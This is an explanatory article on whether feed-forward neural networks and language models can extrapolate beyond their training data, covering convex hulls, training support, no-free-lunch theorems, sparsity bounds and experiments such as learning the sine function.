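# Can gradient-trained feed-forward networks extrapolate beyond their training data?

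## What are these networks, and what is claimed about their limits?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a feed-forward network, signals pass once from input to output through a fixed number of layers. To set the weights, engineers usually collect examples that each pair an input with the output they want. A procedure called gradient descent then changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are close to those in the examples. Networks of this kind read handwriting and help diagnose disease from X-ray images. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces text by running a very large feed-forward network repeatedly.

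People have disagreed since at least the 1990s about how far such a network can get beyond its examples. Learning from examples works. The deep-learning model AlphaFold 2, for example, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, a high fraction of them accurately. But even computer scientists struggle to understand why some models do so well on new data (Beisbart 2026, *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*). Critics hold that the networks can only interpolate between their examples, that they cannot surpass whoever supplied the examples, and that no set of correct answers could specify general intelligence. People often conflate these claims, although evidence for one may be irrelevant to another. Each claim is easier to understand with a network small enough to compute by hand.

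### A network with nine weights

The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* defines a feed-forward network as a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))). Each function in the chain is a layer, the number of layers is the depth, and each number that a layer puts out belongs to one unit. Kang, in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, works through a network of depth two, with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise:

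h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

This network computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 when both or neither are. For the input (1, 1), the hidden units give 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

Suppose training has not yet got this far, and the last weight is −1 instead of −2. The network still gives the right answer for three of the four possible inputs. For the input (1, 1), it gives 2 − 1 = 1, but the target, the desired output, is 0, so the squared error is (1 − 0)² = 1.

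Gradient descent uses the slope of this error with respect to each weight, which is how fast the error would grow if that weight grew a little. The slope with respect to the output is 2 × (1 − 0) = 2. The weight from h₁ to the output multiplies a signal of 2, so its slope is 2 × 2 = 4, and the weight from h₂ has slope 2 × 1 = 2. A constant added at the output, so far zero, has slope 2. The same calculation continues backwards through the hidden units. Since the weight from h₁ to the output is 1, and both inputs are 1, the two weights and the constant inside h₁ all have slope 2. Those inside h₂, whose weight to the output is −1, have slope −2.

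One gradient step subtracts a small multiple of each slope from the matching weight. With a multiple of 0.01 the network becomes:

h₁ = max(0, 0.98x₁ + 0.98x₂ − 0.02)

h₂ = max(0, 1.02x₁ + 1.02x₂ − 0.98)

y = 0.96h₁ − 1.02h₂ − 0.02

For (1, 1) the output is now about 0.76 and the squared error about 0.58. The step has also moved the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0) from 1, which was exactly right, to 0.86. But the total error over all four inputs has fallen from 1 to about 0.62, and training goes through the examples many times so that such side effects can even out. Kang notes that the procedure only has to reach a sufficiently low error, not the lowest one possible.

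Correcting a network's output for one input also changes its outputs for other inputs, including inputs that appear in no example. This is how a network comes to give useful answers to new cases, but it is also why nobody directly controls those answers. Kang's finished network gives −4 for the input (3, 3), and the four examples don't determine whether −4 is right.

### What training aims at, and how to test it

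Supervised learning is learning from pairs of inputs and targets. In Barto and Dietterich's formulation, from *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, a fixed source produces inputs x with probabilities D(x), and each input has a target y. The learner must find a function h with the lowest expected loss, Σ D(x) L(y, h(x)), where the loss L measures how far an output is from its target. The squared error above is one example of L. D is the training distribution, and the region of inputs it can produce is its support.

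An input with probability zero contributes nothing to the sum in the formula, so a network can be perfect by this standard even if it fails badly on such inputs. Barto and Dietterich's example is a program that reads the 95 printable characters of the ASCII set. Greek and Hebrew letters never occur in its training data, so the training objective doesn't constrain what it does with them.

Low error on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will do well even on new inputs of the same kind. *Fundamentals of ML*, a chapter of the textbook Deep Learning with Python, demonstrates this by shuffling the labels of the training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so that the labels have no relation to the images. A modest network still fits these labels better and better as training goes on, by memorizing them, but it does not improve on images kept out of training.

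For this reason engineers use a held-out test, in which they set some examples aside before training and measure the network's error on those. The held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, so the test shows whether the network generalizes within the training distribution. An out-of-distribution test draws its inputs from a different source. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, described a simple one in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He trained a network to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. It did well on even numbers but failed on odd ones. Every even binary number ends in 0, so no training example had required a final 1.

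A held-out test could not have revealed that failure. But an out-of-distribution test does not necessarily test extrapolation, because inputs from a new source may fall within the region that the training examples covered. Researchers disagree about how to define that region.

### Language models

A language model fits this description more closely than its behaviour might suggest. Its input is the text so far, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One feed-forward pass gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Engineers also use "feed-forward" for one component inside each layer of these models, but here it means the whole pass.) A program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the same network on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes.

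Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses examples from existing documents. Each input is a stretch of text, and the target is the token that came next. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token, which is about 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and 0.69 for 0.5. Nobody has to label the examples, because the documents already contain the targets. Training still has the form of supervised learning, and gradient descent adjusts the weights in the same way as in the network with nine weights.

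The network has no internal loop, but each pass can use the text that earlier passes produced. Silver and Sutton (2025) observe in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a model that adds tokens to its own context can in principle "execute arbitrary algorithms before outputting a final result". A limit on what a fixed number of layers can compute in one pass therefore need not apply to a model that writes out intermediate steps before answering.

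After pretraining, developers usually train the model on chosen input-output pairs (supervised fine-tuning) and then on rewards (reinforcement learning). In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a program for formal mathematics that began with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system.

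Instructive feedback gives the correct output, whatever the learner did. Evaluative feedback rates the learner's output without giving the correct one. "Instruction" here does not refer to chatbot prompts or to "instruction tuning", the practice of fine-tuning a model to follow requests. When the small network gave 1 for the input (1, 1), the target 0 was instructive feedback. A bare score of "poor" would have been evaluative, and the learner would have had to try other outputs to find a better one. Barto and Dietterich compare learning from evaluative feedback to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. The strength indicator shows how good the signal is at the current spot, but not which way to go.

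### Three claims about limits

The critics' first claim, the interpolation claim, varies in strength. In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus distinguished interpolation between known examples from extrapolation beyond the space they cover, and argued that neural networks generally need plenty of data, and test cases similar to it, to generalize well. Two years later he wrote that networks like the one in his copying test generalize "poorly" outside that space, which allows for exceptions. *Deep Learning with Python* makes the claim without exceptions, advising its readers never to expect "anything more than crude interpolation between its training samples" from a deep-learning model. A later chapter, *Future of AI*, extends the claim to language models, describing such a model as "helpless" when faced with something that has no direct equivalent in its training data.

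*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) makes a more technical version of the claim, that a trained network interpolates in a space of gradients, where two inputs are close if they would push the weights in similar directions. This is very different from interpolating between raw images or sentences. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that some researchers instead argue that almost all practical predictions from high-dimensional data are already extrapolation. Both views can be right if they refer to different regions, so the interpolation claim is not definite until someone specifies which region the examples are supposed to cover.

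The ceiling claim is that a learner can't outperform the people or programs that supplied its examples. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a performance "ceiling", set by the quality of the expert's demonstrations, that remains even when the imitation is perfect. *Echo* (2026) similarly claims that training AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by taking actions) on a fixed stock of human data limits them to the capabilities of their demonstrators. Silver and Sutton write more cautiously that imitating humans "likely cannot" by itself achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics, which allows that it might in some.

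This claim is ambiguous because "the source" could mean one teacher, the best of many teachers, or all of them combined. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes this point about language models, which are trained on almost all sources of written text rather than one person's output. A system that drew on all of that text could plan with a breadth of knowledge that no single person has. A ceiling at the level of everything humanity has written down would be a much less severe limit than one at the level of the average contributor.

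The specification claim concerns the answers themselves. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist Deutsch (2019) argues that an artificial general intelligence, unlike every present-day program, would have "no fixed, testable criterion for what shall be a successful output". His reason is that a thinker creates and revises its own objectives as it goes, so nobody can write the criterion down beforehand. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, makes the weaker, more practical claim that when a system learns by interacting with its surroundings, it is often impractical to obtain examples that are both correct and representative of all the situations in which it will have to act. Sutton and Barto are objecting to instructive feedback, and they offer rewards as the remedy. Deutsch rejects rewards too, and calls it "poison" for an artificial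 general intelligence to have its decisions governed by rewards and punishments from outside. The narrower claim that correct answers are not enough could be true even if he is wrong about rewards.

### Why the claims are independent

Suppose a hundred surveyors each estimate the same set of distances, with independent errors of typically 10 metres. The average of their estimates for each distance is typically off by only 1 metre, and a network minimises squared error by outputting that average. A network trained on all the estimates could therefore beat every surveyor while only interpolating within the range of distances they measured. It would then have broken through the ceiling, at least if the ceiling is the skill of any individual surveyor.

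The reverse is also conceivable. A teacher might supply sums of pairs of numbers below 100, and the trained network might add correctly up to a million. The small network above could represent this rule for positive numbers, with a weight of 1 from h₁ to the output and a weight of 0 from h₂. Gradient descent might not find those weights, but if it did, the interpolation claim would be false of that network on any ordinary way of drawing the region. The ceiling claim would still hold, since the teacher can add large numbers too.

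The specification claim does not depend on how networks behave, because it would apply to any learner that receives only correct answers. Even if networks extrapolated well and outdid their teachers at every task whose correct answers can be written down, there could still be work, such as inventing a new scientific explanation, for which nobody could write them down. If Deutsch is wrong, and someone could list the right response to every situation a general intelligence might meet, then the specification claim is false. The other two claims may well be true even then, because a network trained on a sample of that list might still fail on situations unlike those in the sample, and it could at best match the list. The interpolation claim would matter less, though, as the sample grew to cover more of the situations that actually arise.

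## What counts as going beyond the training data?

Whether an input lies beyond the training data can depend on how one describes the input. Marcus trained his copying network only on even binary numbers. If those included 6 and 8, then 7 counts as interpolation on the number line, because it lies between them. In binary, 6, 7 and 8 are 0110, 0111 and 1000. If each number is treated as a list of digits, 7 counts as extrapolation, because every training example ends in 0 and no weighted average of them, taken digit by digit, can end in 1.

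Researchers also use "interpolation" to mean that a network reproduces every training target exactly, so that its training error is zero. This sense, common in deep learning theory, does not depend on where a new input lies. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* describes an "interpolation threshold", the size at which a network first reaches zero training error. Test error often peaks around this size and falls again in still larger networks. The finished nine-weight network for "exclusive or" fits its four examples exactly, so it interpolates in this sense even when its next input is (3, 3), far from all of them. A network that has memorized shuffled labels also interpolates in this sense.

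### Hull, support and combination

Under the usual geometric definition, an input is beyond the training data if it lies outside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training inputs. The hull consists of all weighted averages of the training inputs, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For inputs that are single numbers, it is the range from the smallest to the largest. For the four "exclusive or" examples, it is a square, with (0.5, 0.5) inside and (3, 3) outside. According to *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), Courrieu first used the hull in 1994 as a "validity domain" for feed-forward networks, the region where one may rely on a fitted model.

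*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the support, the region of inputs that the training source can produce, to distinguish two kinds of out-of-distribution test. In the first, the test source produces the same inputs as the training source but in different proportions, so every input is still in the support. In the second, called out-of-support, the test source sometimes produces inputs from a region where the training source has probability zero. The paper uses the word "extrapolation" only for this second kind. One special case of it is the out-of-combination test, where each part of the input is familiar from training but the parts may not have occurred together.

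The hull and the support can disagree. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) studies problems in which each training example varies a single factor and the test inputs vary several at once, as in predicting the effect of a combination of drugs. Suppose the training data cover doses from 0 to 10 milligrams of drug A alone, and the same for drug B. A patient who takes 4 milligrams of each is inside the hull, because

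(4, 4) = 0.4 × (10, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 10) + 0.2 × (0, 0).

But the training source never produces such a patient, so the point is outside the support. A patient who takes 8 milligrams of each drug is outside both the hull and the support. If the drugs interact, a network could be badly wrong about either patient, even though the first is inside the hull.

Whether an input counts as unfamiliar or as a new combination of familiar parts can also depend on how it is described. If the training inputs run from 0 to 10, the input 13 is outside their range. But 13 is also 8 + 5, and the training data contain both the input 8 and pairs of inputs that differ by 5. Netanyahu and colleagues rewrite inputs this way because, under certain conditions, the new combination is easier to handle than the unfamiliar number.

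With images, the opposite usually happens. A held-out test photograph is in the support because it is drawn from the same distribution as the training photographs, but it is almost certainly outside the hull.

### Why new images fall outside the hull

An image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space of 784 dimensions. It lies in the hull only if some blend of the training images matches it in every pixel. No blend can match it if one of its pixels is brighter than the same pixel in every training image, or if any weighted sum of its pixels is larger than the same sum for every training image. More dimensions allow more such sums, which gives an image more ways to fall outside the hull.

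Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that interpolation in the hull sense almost never happens on data with more than about 100 dimensions. They rely partly on a theorem that they credit to Bárány and Füredi. Pick N training points and one new point at random from a d-dimensional ball, with every part of the ball equally likely. As they state the theorem, the probability that the new point falls in the hull of the others behaves as follows when d grows:

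- it tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d;
- it tends to 0 if N is less than 2^(d/2)/d.

For d = 100, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion points. The experiments used about a million training images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and each image consists of 150,528 numbers.

Only the second half of this statement is right. With around 2^(d/2) points, at least one point in the sample is likely to lie inside the hull of the rest, but it takes far more points before a typical new one does. For a ball, the correct threshold is roughly d^(d/2), which Pivovarov proved in 2007. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) cites this result. For d = 100, the threshold is 10¹⁰⁰ points for a ball and about 2.14^d, or 10³³, for a cube. The correction strengthens the conclusion that Balestriero and colleagues drew.

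The ball is hard to fill because nearly all of its volume is close to its surface. With d = 100, a ball of nine tenths the radius holds 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 0.003 percent. A new point is therefore almost always near the surface, while averages of training points from different directions lie closer to the center. The hull would contain the new point only if some training point lay in almost the same direction, and there are too many directions to cover. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) had already concluded that, for data that really vary in many dimensions, even ordinary generalization to new inputs from the same source requires extrapolation in the hull sense.

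Real images do not fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. In one set of tests, they turned each image into 512 numbers, using either a random linear mapping of the pixels or a network already trained on ImageNet. They then picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and, using only those, counted how many test images fell in the hull of the training images.

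| Images | Source of the 512 numbers | In hull, 10 numbers | In hull, 20 numbers | In hull, 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | random mapping | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST | trained network | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | random mapping | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR | trained network | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | random mapping | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| ImageNet | trained network | 90% | 26% | 1% |

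An image that is outside the hull on 30 of its numbers is also outside it on all 512, so the shares for the full description can only be lower than those in the last column. The figures also fit badly with the first half of the theorem as stated. For 30 dimensions its threshold is only about 1,100 points, and MNIST and CIFAR had 50,000 training images each. (The theorem concerns balls and very large d, so this is a hint rather than a contradiction.)

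### How far outside, and on which description?

A test image outside the hull can be close to it or far from it. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured this distance for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that every test image was outside the hull. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, while pairs of training images were 4,838 units apart on average and 13,621 at most. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values at random, the test images were much farther from the hull. Real test images are therefore fairly close to the hull compared with random data, but the gap isn't negligible, because moving an image onto the hull visibly changed the object in it.

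Yousefzadeh distinguishes moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training set from extrapolation beyond that scope, such as going from pictures of shoes to tumours in liver scans. People who doubt that networks extrapolate usually mean the second kind.

Others reply that the hull of the pixels is the wrong region to use. François Chollet, who wrote *Deep Learning with Python*, argues that the relevant interpolation happens on a "latent manifold", a lower-dimensional and usually curved surface on which natural data lie. Suppose, for example, that the training inputs lie every 10 degrees around a circle of radius 1, and the test input is at 15 degrees. Along the circle, the test input is midway between two training inputs. In the plane, it is outside their hull, a polygon with 36 corners, by less than 0.004. Adding training points shrinks this gap, but a new point on the circle will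 never fall inside the hull.

Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this reply. They sampled data from a one-dimensional curve that wound through a high-dimensional space, and found that the number of samples needed for new points to fall inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. This result is correct but doesn't address Chollet's point, because he would measure position along the curve, as one would use the angle on the circle.

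Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tried to measure something like the angle. The networks classified MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and had 128 units in their last hidden layer. Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder to compress those 128 numbers into 2, 4, 8 or 16 and then reconstruct them, and fed the reconstructions back into the original network. Eight numbers, and sometimes only four, were enough to preserve its accuracy. Almost all test images lay in the hull of the training images in these small spaces, but not in the 128-unit layer itself. Yousefzadeh likewise found every CIFAR-10 test image outside the hull in a 64-number layer of a trained network.

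Being inside the hull in eight dimensions is not very informative, since tens of thousands of training points will surround most new points in so small a space. Even the random mapping to 10 numbers left more than 80 percent of test images inside. It is more informative that so few numbers preserve the accuracy, but they summarize the last hidden layer of a network that only has to choose between ten classes, after most of the processing is done. Unfamiliar inputs are mapped to that layer too, and Yousefzadeh notes that a network trained on CIFAR-10 may confidently classify a handwritten digit as a cat. The digit could well be inside the hull in that layer, and the classification would still be wrong.

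Bonnasse-Gahot's other result is more useful. With 16 numbers, only about half of the test images were in the hull, which made it possible to compare being in the hull with being close to a training example. Closeness was the better predictor of a correct answer. Images far from every training example were more likely to get the wrong label even inside the hull, and images just outside it but near an example were likely to get the right one. Being in the hull had no reliable effect of its own across the networks and image collections. (Some of the weaker CIFAR-10 networks departed from the pattern on certain measures of distance.)

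This suggests defining extrapolation by degree, as distance from the nearest training example in the network's internal representation. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) also uses a network's learned features to give a graded measure instead of a yes-or-no answer. For language models, *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) measures distance from the training support. It considers all models of a given type that match exactly on the support and examines how much they can differ at a given distance from it. This possible difference grows with distance.

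### Ideas absent from the corpus

Critics of language models often describe the limit less geometrically, saying that a model can't produce an idea that appears nowhere in its training text. *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) tries to make this precise. A task lies beyond the "novelty horizon" if it requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training support, causal reasoning that the learned correlations don't encode, or information from after the training cutoff. The paper concludes that language models cannot generate valid scientific data for such tasks.

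Their evidence comes from an experiment on a short circuit with diodes. They compared real measurements with data generated by scripts that a language model wrote, first from basic circuit values and then from the full experimental procedure. The real voltages, currents and resistances disagreed with one another by several thousandths of an ohm, as readings from independent instruments do, whereas the generated ones agreed to within a computer's rounding error. Even with the full procedure, all the generated voltages fell in the wrong range.

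The model clearly failed to simulate this experiment, but it is less clear whether it failed because the task was beyond a horizon. A corpus of text has no convex hull until someone specifies how texts become points in a space. Kimuya and colleagues place the circuit outside the hull because the corpus lacks a specific conjunction of concepts, such as semiconductor physics and time-resolved measurement. That conjunction sounds like a new combination of familiar parts. The condition about the training cutoff also limits people, who can't report the result of a later measurement unless someone tells them.

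It is also hard to show that an idea is absent from a corpus. A new proof uses known symbols and usually some known techniques, so one reader may see a new idea where another sees old ideas rearranged. A fair test would need a description of the idea specific enough to search for, and either a search of the training text or good evidence that nobody had the idea before the training cutoff.

### What "it only interpolates" asserts

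The phrase could mean that a network is reliable only within the region its training data cover. If that region is the convex hull of the raw inputs, the claim is false, because every MNIST test digit lies outside the hull and ordinary networks classify nearly all of them correctly. But almost every new input lies outside the hull, so classifying one correctly doesn't show that a network can handle unfamiliar inputs. The MNIST result also doesn't refute Chollet's version of the claim.

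The claim about the manifold is testable only if someone identifies the manifold before seeing the results. Otherwise, a critic can infer from a network's success that the input was on the manifold, which makes the claim trivial. The graded version avoids this problem because an experimenter can measure distances first and check the network's answers afterwards. Bonnasse-Gahot's results support the graded version for small image classifiers, but they don't show how quickly accuracy falls in other networks or on other tasks.

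If the region is the support, meaning all the inputs the training source could produce, then ordinary held-out tests are irrelevant because they never leave it. The claim that feed-forward networks cannot extrapolate then means that they fail on inputs outside the support. This is not true of every network, since a feed-forward network can be linear and, as Netanyahu and colleagues point out, a linear model fitted to a linear problem extrapolates correctly. How often gradient descent finds a rule that holds outside the support on less simple problems is still an open question.

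New combinations make for cleaner tests, because the experimenter chooses which ones to withhold. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* cites an image-recognition model that failed to recognize cows on a beach because it had learned to rely on backgrounds such as grass. One such failure shows that familiar parts are not always enough, but it doesn't show that networks never combine them correctly. If a language model produced even one sound idea that was verifiably absent from its training corpus, that would refute the claim that language models cannot do so, while repeated failures would only make the claim more plausible.

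## Can training examples settle what is right outside them?

Training examples can't do this by themselves. Suppose a learner has seen that 1 goes with 2, 2 with 4, and 3 with 6. The rule y = 2x fits, and so does

y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at all three examples. At x = 4 the added term is 6c, so a suitable c makes the answer for 4 anything at all. A fourth example would only add another factor to the product. The same goes for any learner, whether it is a network or a child, so the argument can't show that networks extrapolate worse than people do.

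### Hume, grue and a red pixel

David Hume argued in 1739 that past experience cannot prove what will happen in cases not yet observed. People expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has. If someone asks why the past should be a guide to the future, they can only reply that it has been so far, and that reply assumes what it is meant to prove.

Nelson Goodman added in 1946 that even someone who trusts the past as a guide to the future has to choose which pattern to extend. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a version in which "grue" means green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far supports "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally. Goodman argued that whether green is the simpler idea depends on one's vocabulary. In ours, grue needs a date in its definition and green doesn't. But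 people who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen means blue until that date and green thereafter, would have to define green as "grue until January 1, 2030, and bleen thereafter", and green would seem contrived to them.

Aaronson and colleagues give a modern version of this problem, in which a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photos that all happen to have a red pixel in the top-left corner. The network might learn the intended rule, or it might learn one that gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. This second rule is the "exclusive or" of the animal and the pixel colour, a function that two hidden units can compute, so it would use very little of a large network's capacity. The training photos are consistent with both rules, although nobody expects a practical system to make this mistake.

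### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, make this argument by counting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. A learner has tried six kinds and must predict whether the other two are tasty, which leaves four possible labelings. Whatever it predicts, it will be right about both kinds under one labeling, one kind under two, and neither under the fourth. Averaged over the four labelings, its error is one half, the same as for guessing. This holds even for a learner that always predicts the opposite of the pattern it has seen.

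The average treats all target rules as equally likely. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that every method then ties because, for each distribution on which a classifier does well, there is an inverse one on which it does badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the assumption of equal likelihood "an explicit assumption that learning is impossible". There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the eight kinds of oatmeal, and giving each way the same probability is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for every kind, so the bowls already tasted carry no information about the rest.

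The No Free Lunch theorems treat all possible rules as equally likely. Wolpert, who published the first of the theorems, agrees in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that nobody need believe this, and he regards the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool. However, he points out that knowing only that some rules are likelier than others doesn't help much. A learner does well if the rules it favours are the ones that actually occur, and someone still has to argue that they are. Without such an argument, one can't even justify cross-validation, the practice of choosing between methods by their error on examples kept out of training. Over all possible rules, choosing the method with the highest error wins as often as choosing the one with the lowest.

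The theorems are no more an obstacle to extrapolation than to interpolation. The count for the oatmeal doesn't depend on where the two untried kinds lie, so if it ruled out extrapolation it would also rule out interpolation, and networks do classify new digits. The theorems still support a more modest conclusion, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse: any method that works from data alone must have an inductive bias, a preference among the rules that fit. They add that many standard methods take this bias as an explicit second input. The user supplies a class of candidate rules along with the data, and the theory guarantees good results relative to that class.

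For new inputs from the training source, a limited class and enough examples are all it takes. Inputs from elsewhere require a further assumption.

### What sparsity buys

Aaronson and colleagues assume that the right answer depends on only a few features of the input. Each input has n features, and a rule is k-sparse if it uses at most k of them. The true rule f is k-sparse, and the learner picks some k-sparse rule h that fits every training example.

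The proof begins with the training distribution. A measure called the VC dimension describes how flexible a class of rules is: it is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules with a low VC dimension can't fit arbitrary labels, so it means something when one of them fits a large sample. Let d be the VC dimension of the candidate rules once someone has fixed which k features they use. The learner doesn't know which k to use, and there are up to nᵏ choices, but this adds only a term proportional to k log n to the flexibility. A classic theorem then gives the number of examples needed:

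m ≥ C × (d + k log n)/ε × log(1/(δε)),

where C is a constant. With this many examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every k-sparse rule that fits them all disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the training source. Irrelevant features are cheap. Making n ten times larger raises k log n by only about 2.3k, using natural logarithms.

Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses, and there are at most 2k of those. If the joint distribution of these features is the same in testing as in training, h and f disagree equally often in both. The other features can change in any way, including to values that never occurred in training, so this can hold even when every test input lies outside the support of the training distribution.

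Restricting a learner to one feature rules out the grue rule, provided that the features are the date and whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire. "Emeralds are green" uses only the kind of stone, but the grue rule also needs the date. The learner can therefore express only the green rule, which carries over to dates after 2030.

The distributions must match on all the features that h uses, not just on those that matter to the true rule. Aaronson and colleagues show why with a small counterexample. Suppose the true rule is f(x) = x₁, and x₂ is 0 throughout training. The rule h(x) = x₁ XOR x₂ (exclusive or) then fits every training example. If x₂ is 1 throughout the test, h is wrong every time, although x₁ has the same distribution as before. The red-pixel classifier fails in the same way. A limit of k = 1 feature would exclude h, but a limit of k = 2 would not. Telling a cat from a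 dog in a real photo may take thousands of pixels, and a limit that high does little to exclude a rule that also uses one irrelevant pixel.

Goodman's objection also applies here. Suppose the features are the date and a single property that equals "emerald" before 2030 and "sapphire" afterwards. The grue rule then uses one feature and the green rule needs two, so a sparse learner will choose grue. Aaronson and colleagues assume that the world reaches a learner through distinguished features, such as sight and hearing, rather than trying to derive the right features from the data. They also prove a version for rules that depend on a few weighted sums of features, so that rotating the coordinates makes no difference, though the number of examples can then grow in proportion to n instead of log n. That version still doesn't answer Goodman's objection, because his redefinition is not a rotation.

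The theorem covers only changes in irrelevant features. Marcus's copying network failed when a relevant feature changed, the final binary digit. Another version of the theorem lets relevant features shift somewhat, as long as nothing common in the test data was too rare in the training data. Marcus's network doesn't meet this condition either, because the final digit never varied in training. To extrapolate along a relevant feature, one has to assume something about the shape of the rule.

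### The sine experiment

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, study this harder case. They consider two candidate rules that typically differ by an amount g on the training range (as a root mean square), and a learner that receives n examples with random noise of size σ. They prove that no procedure can identify the true rule, whichever of the two it is, with a probability higher than

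Φ(√n × g / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For g = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and 100 examples, this is 60 percent, hardly better than a coin toss. With 10,000 examples it is over 99 percent, and the limit has almost no force. If the two rules agree exactly on the training range, then g is zero and the limit stays at 50 percent however many examples there are.

They acknowledge that this limit doesn't apply to their main experiment, because it has no noise. They trained a network with five hidden layers on the sine function between −π and π, and tested it between π and 3π. A polynomial of degree nine matches the sine to within about 1 percent on the training range, but at 3π the polynomial is about 796 and the sine is 0. The network followed neither outside the training range, where its error was 155.9 percent, compared with 0.3 percent inside it.

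Aguilar and colleagues then trained an otherwise identical network on the pair (sin x, cos x), the position of a point on a circle, instead of x. Its error was 0.3 percent both inside and outside the training range. Adding 2π to x goes once around the circle and returns to the same point, so every test input coincided with a point that the training range already covered, and the network only had to interpolate.

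This result is less impressive than it looks, because one of the two new inputs is the answer and the network only had to copy it. A later experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by taking its targets from a random list that repeats with a fixed period, so a network could get the period from the coordinates but not the answers. The networks tested included a transformer, the type behind most language models. With circular coordinates of exactly the right period, they averaged at most 0.2 percent errors at positions beyond the training range. With two standard ways of encoding position, they got at least 96 percent wrong, compared with 99.6 percent for random guessing.

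The coordinates help only if they suit the problem. If the data had come from the polynomial, the circular coordinates would have given an error of 99.8 percent outside the training range. Good coordinates are also not enough on their own. Aguilar and colleagues trained models to predict planets' orbital periods from small orbits and tested them on larger ones. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period plotted against the logarithm of the orbit's size is a straight line. A straight-line fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.8 percent on the larger orbits, but a network given the same logarithms had an error of 60.9 percent because its predictions did not continue the straight line.

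A good fit on the training range doesn't show which coordinates are right. In one test on periodic functions, circular coordinates with a frequency 10 percent too low fitted the training range slightly better than the exact ones, but their error outside it was about 30 times as high. Aguilar and colleagues suggest validating on a narrow strip just beyond the training range instead. For the sine, this picked the circular coordinates in every trial, while ordinary cross-validation picked them in 81 percent. The method requires some examples from the strip, and it can't distinguish between rules that agree on the strip but differ further out.

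A network's random starting weights can determine which of several rules it learns from the same examples. In *Machine Learning Hamiltonian Dynamical Systems with Sparse and Noisy Data* (2026), networks learned the energy of a physical system for positive values of a parameter, then predicted it for negative values, where the system behaves qualitatively differently. With noise-free data, they captured the change at least roughly. But networks that differed only in their random starting weights made significantly different predictions for negative values, even though their training and validation losses were very similar.

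### Smooth functions

A function is analytic if a power series gives its values near every point, as is true of polynomials and the sine. By the identity theorem, two functions that are analytic on the whole number line and agree on an interval, however short, agree everywhere. Knowing such a function exactly on the training range would therefore determine it outside, but real training data are finite and usually noisy, so they don't provide that knowledge. *Extrapolating learned dynamics across bifurcations based on generalized synchronization* (2026) discusses the theorem as a possible reason why its models could predict behaviour beyond their training range, but calls the link "conjectural".

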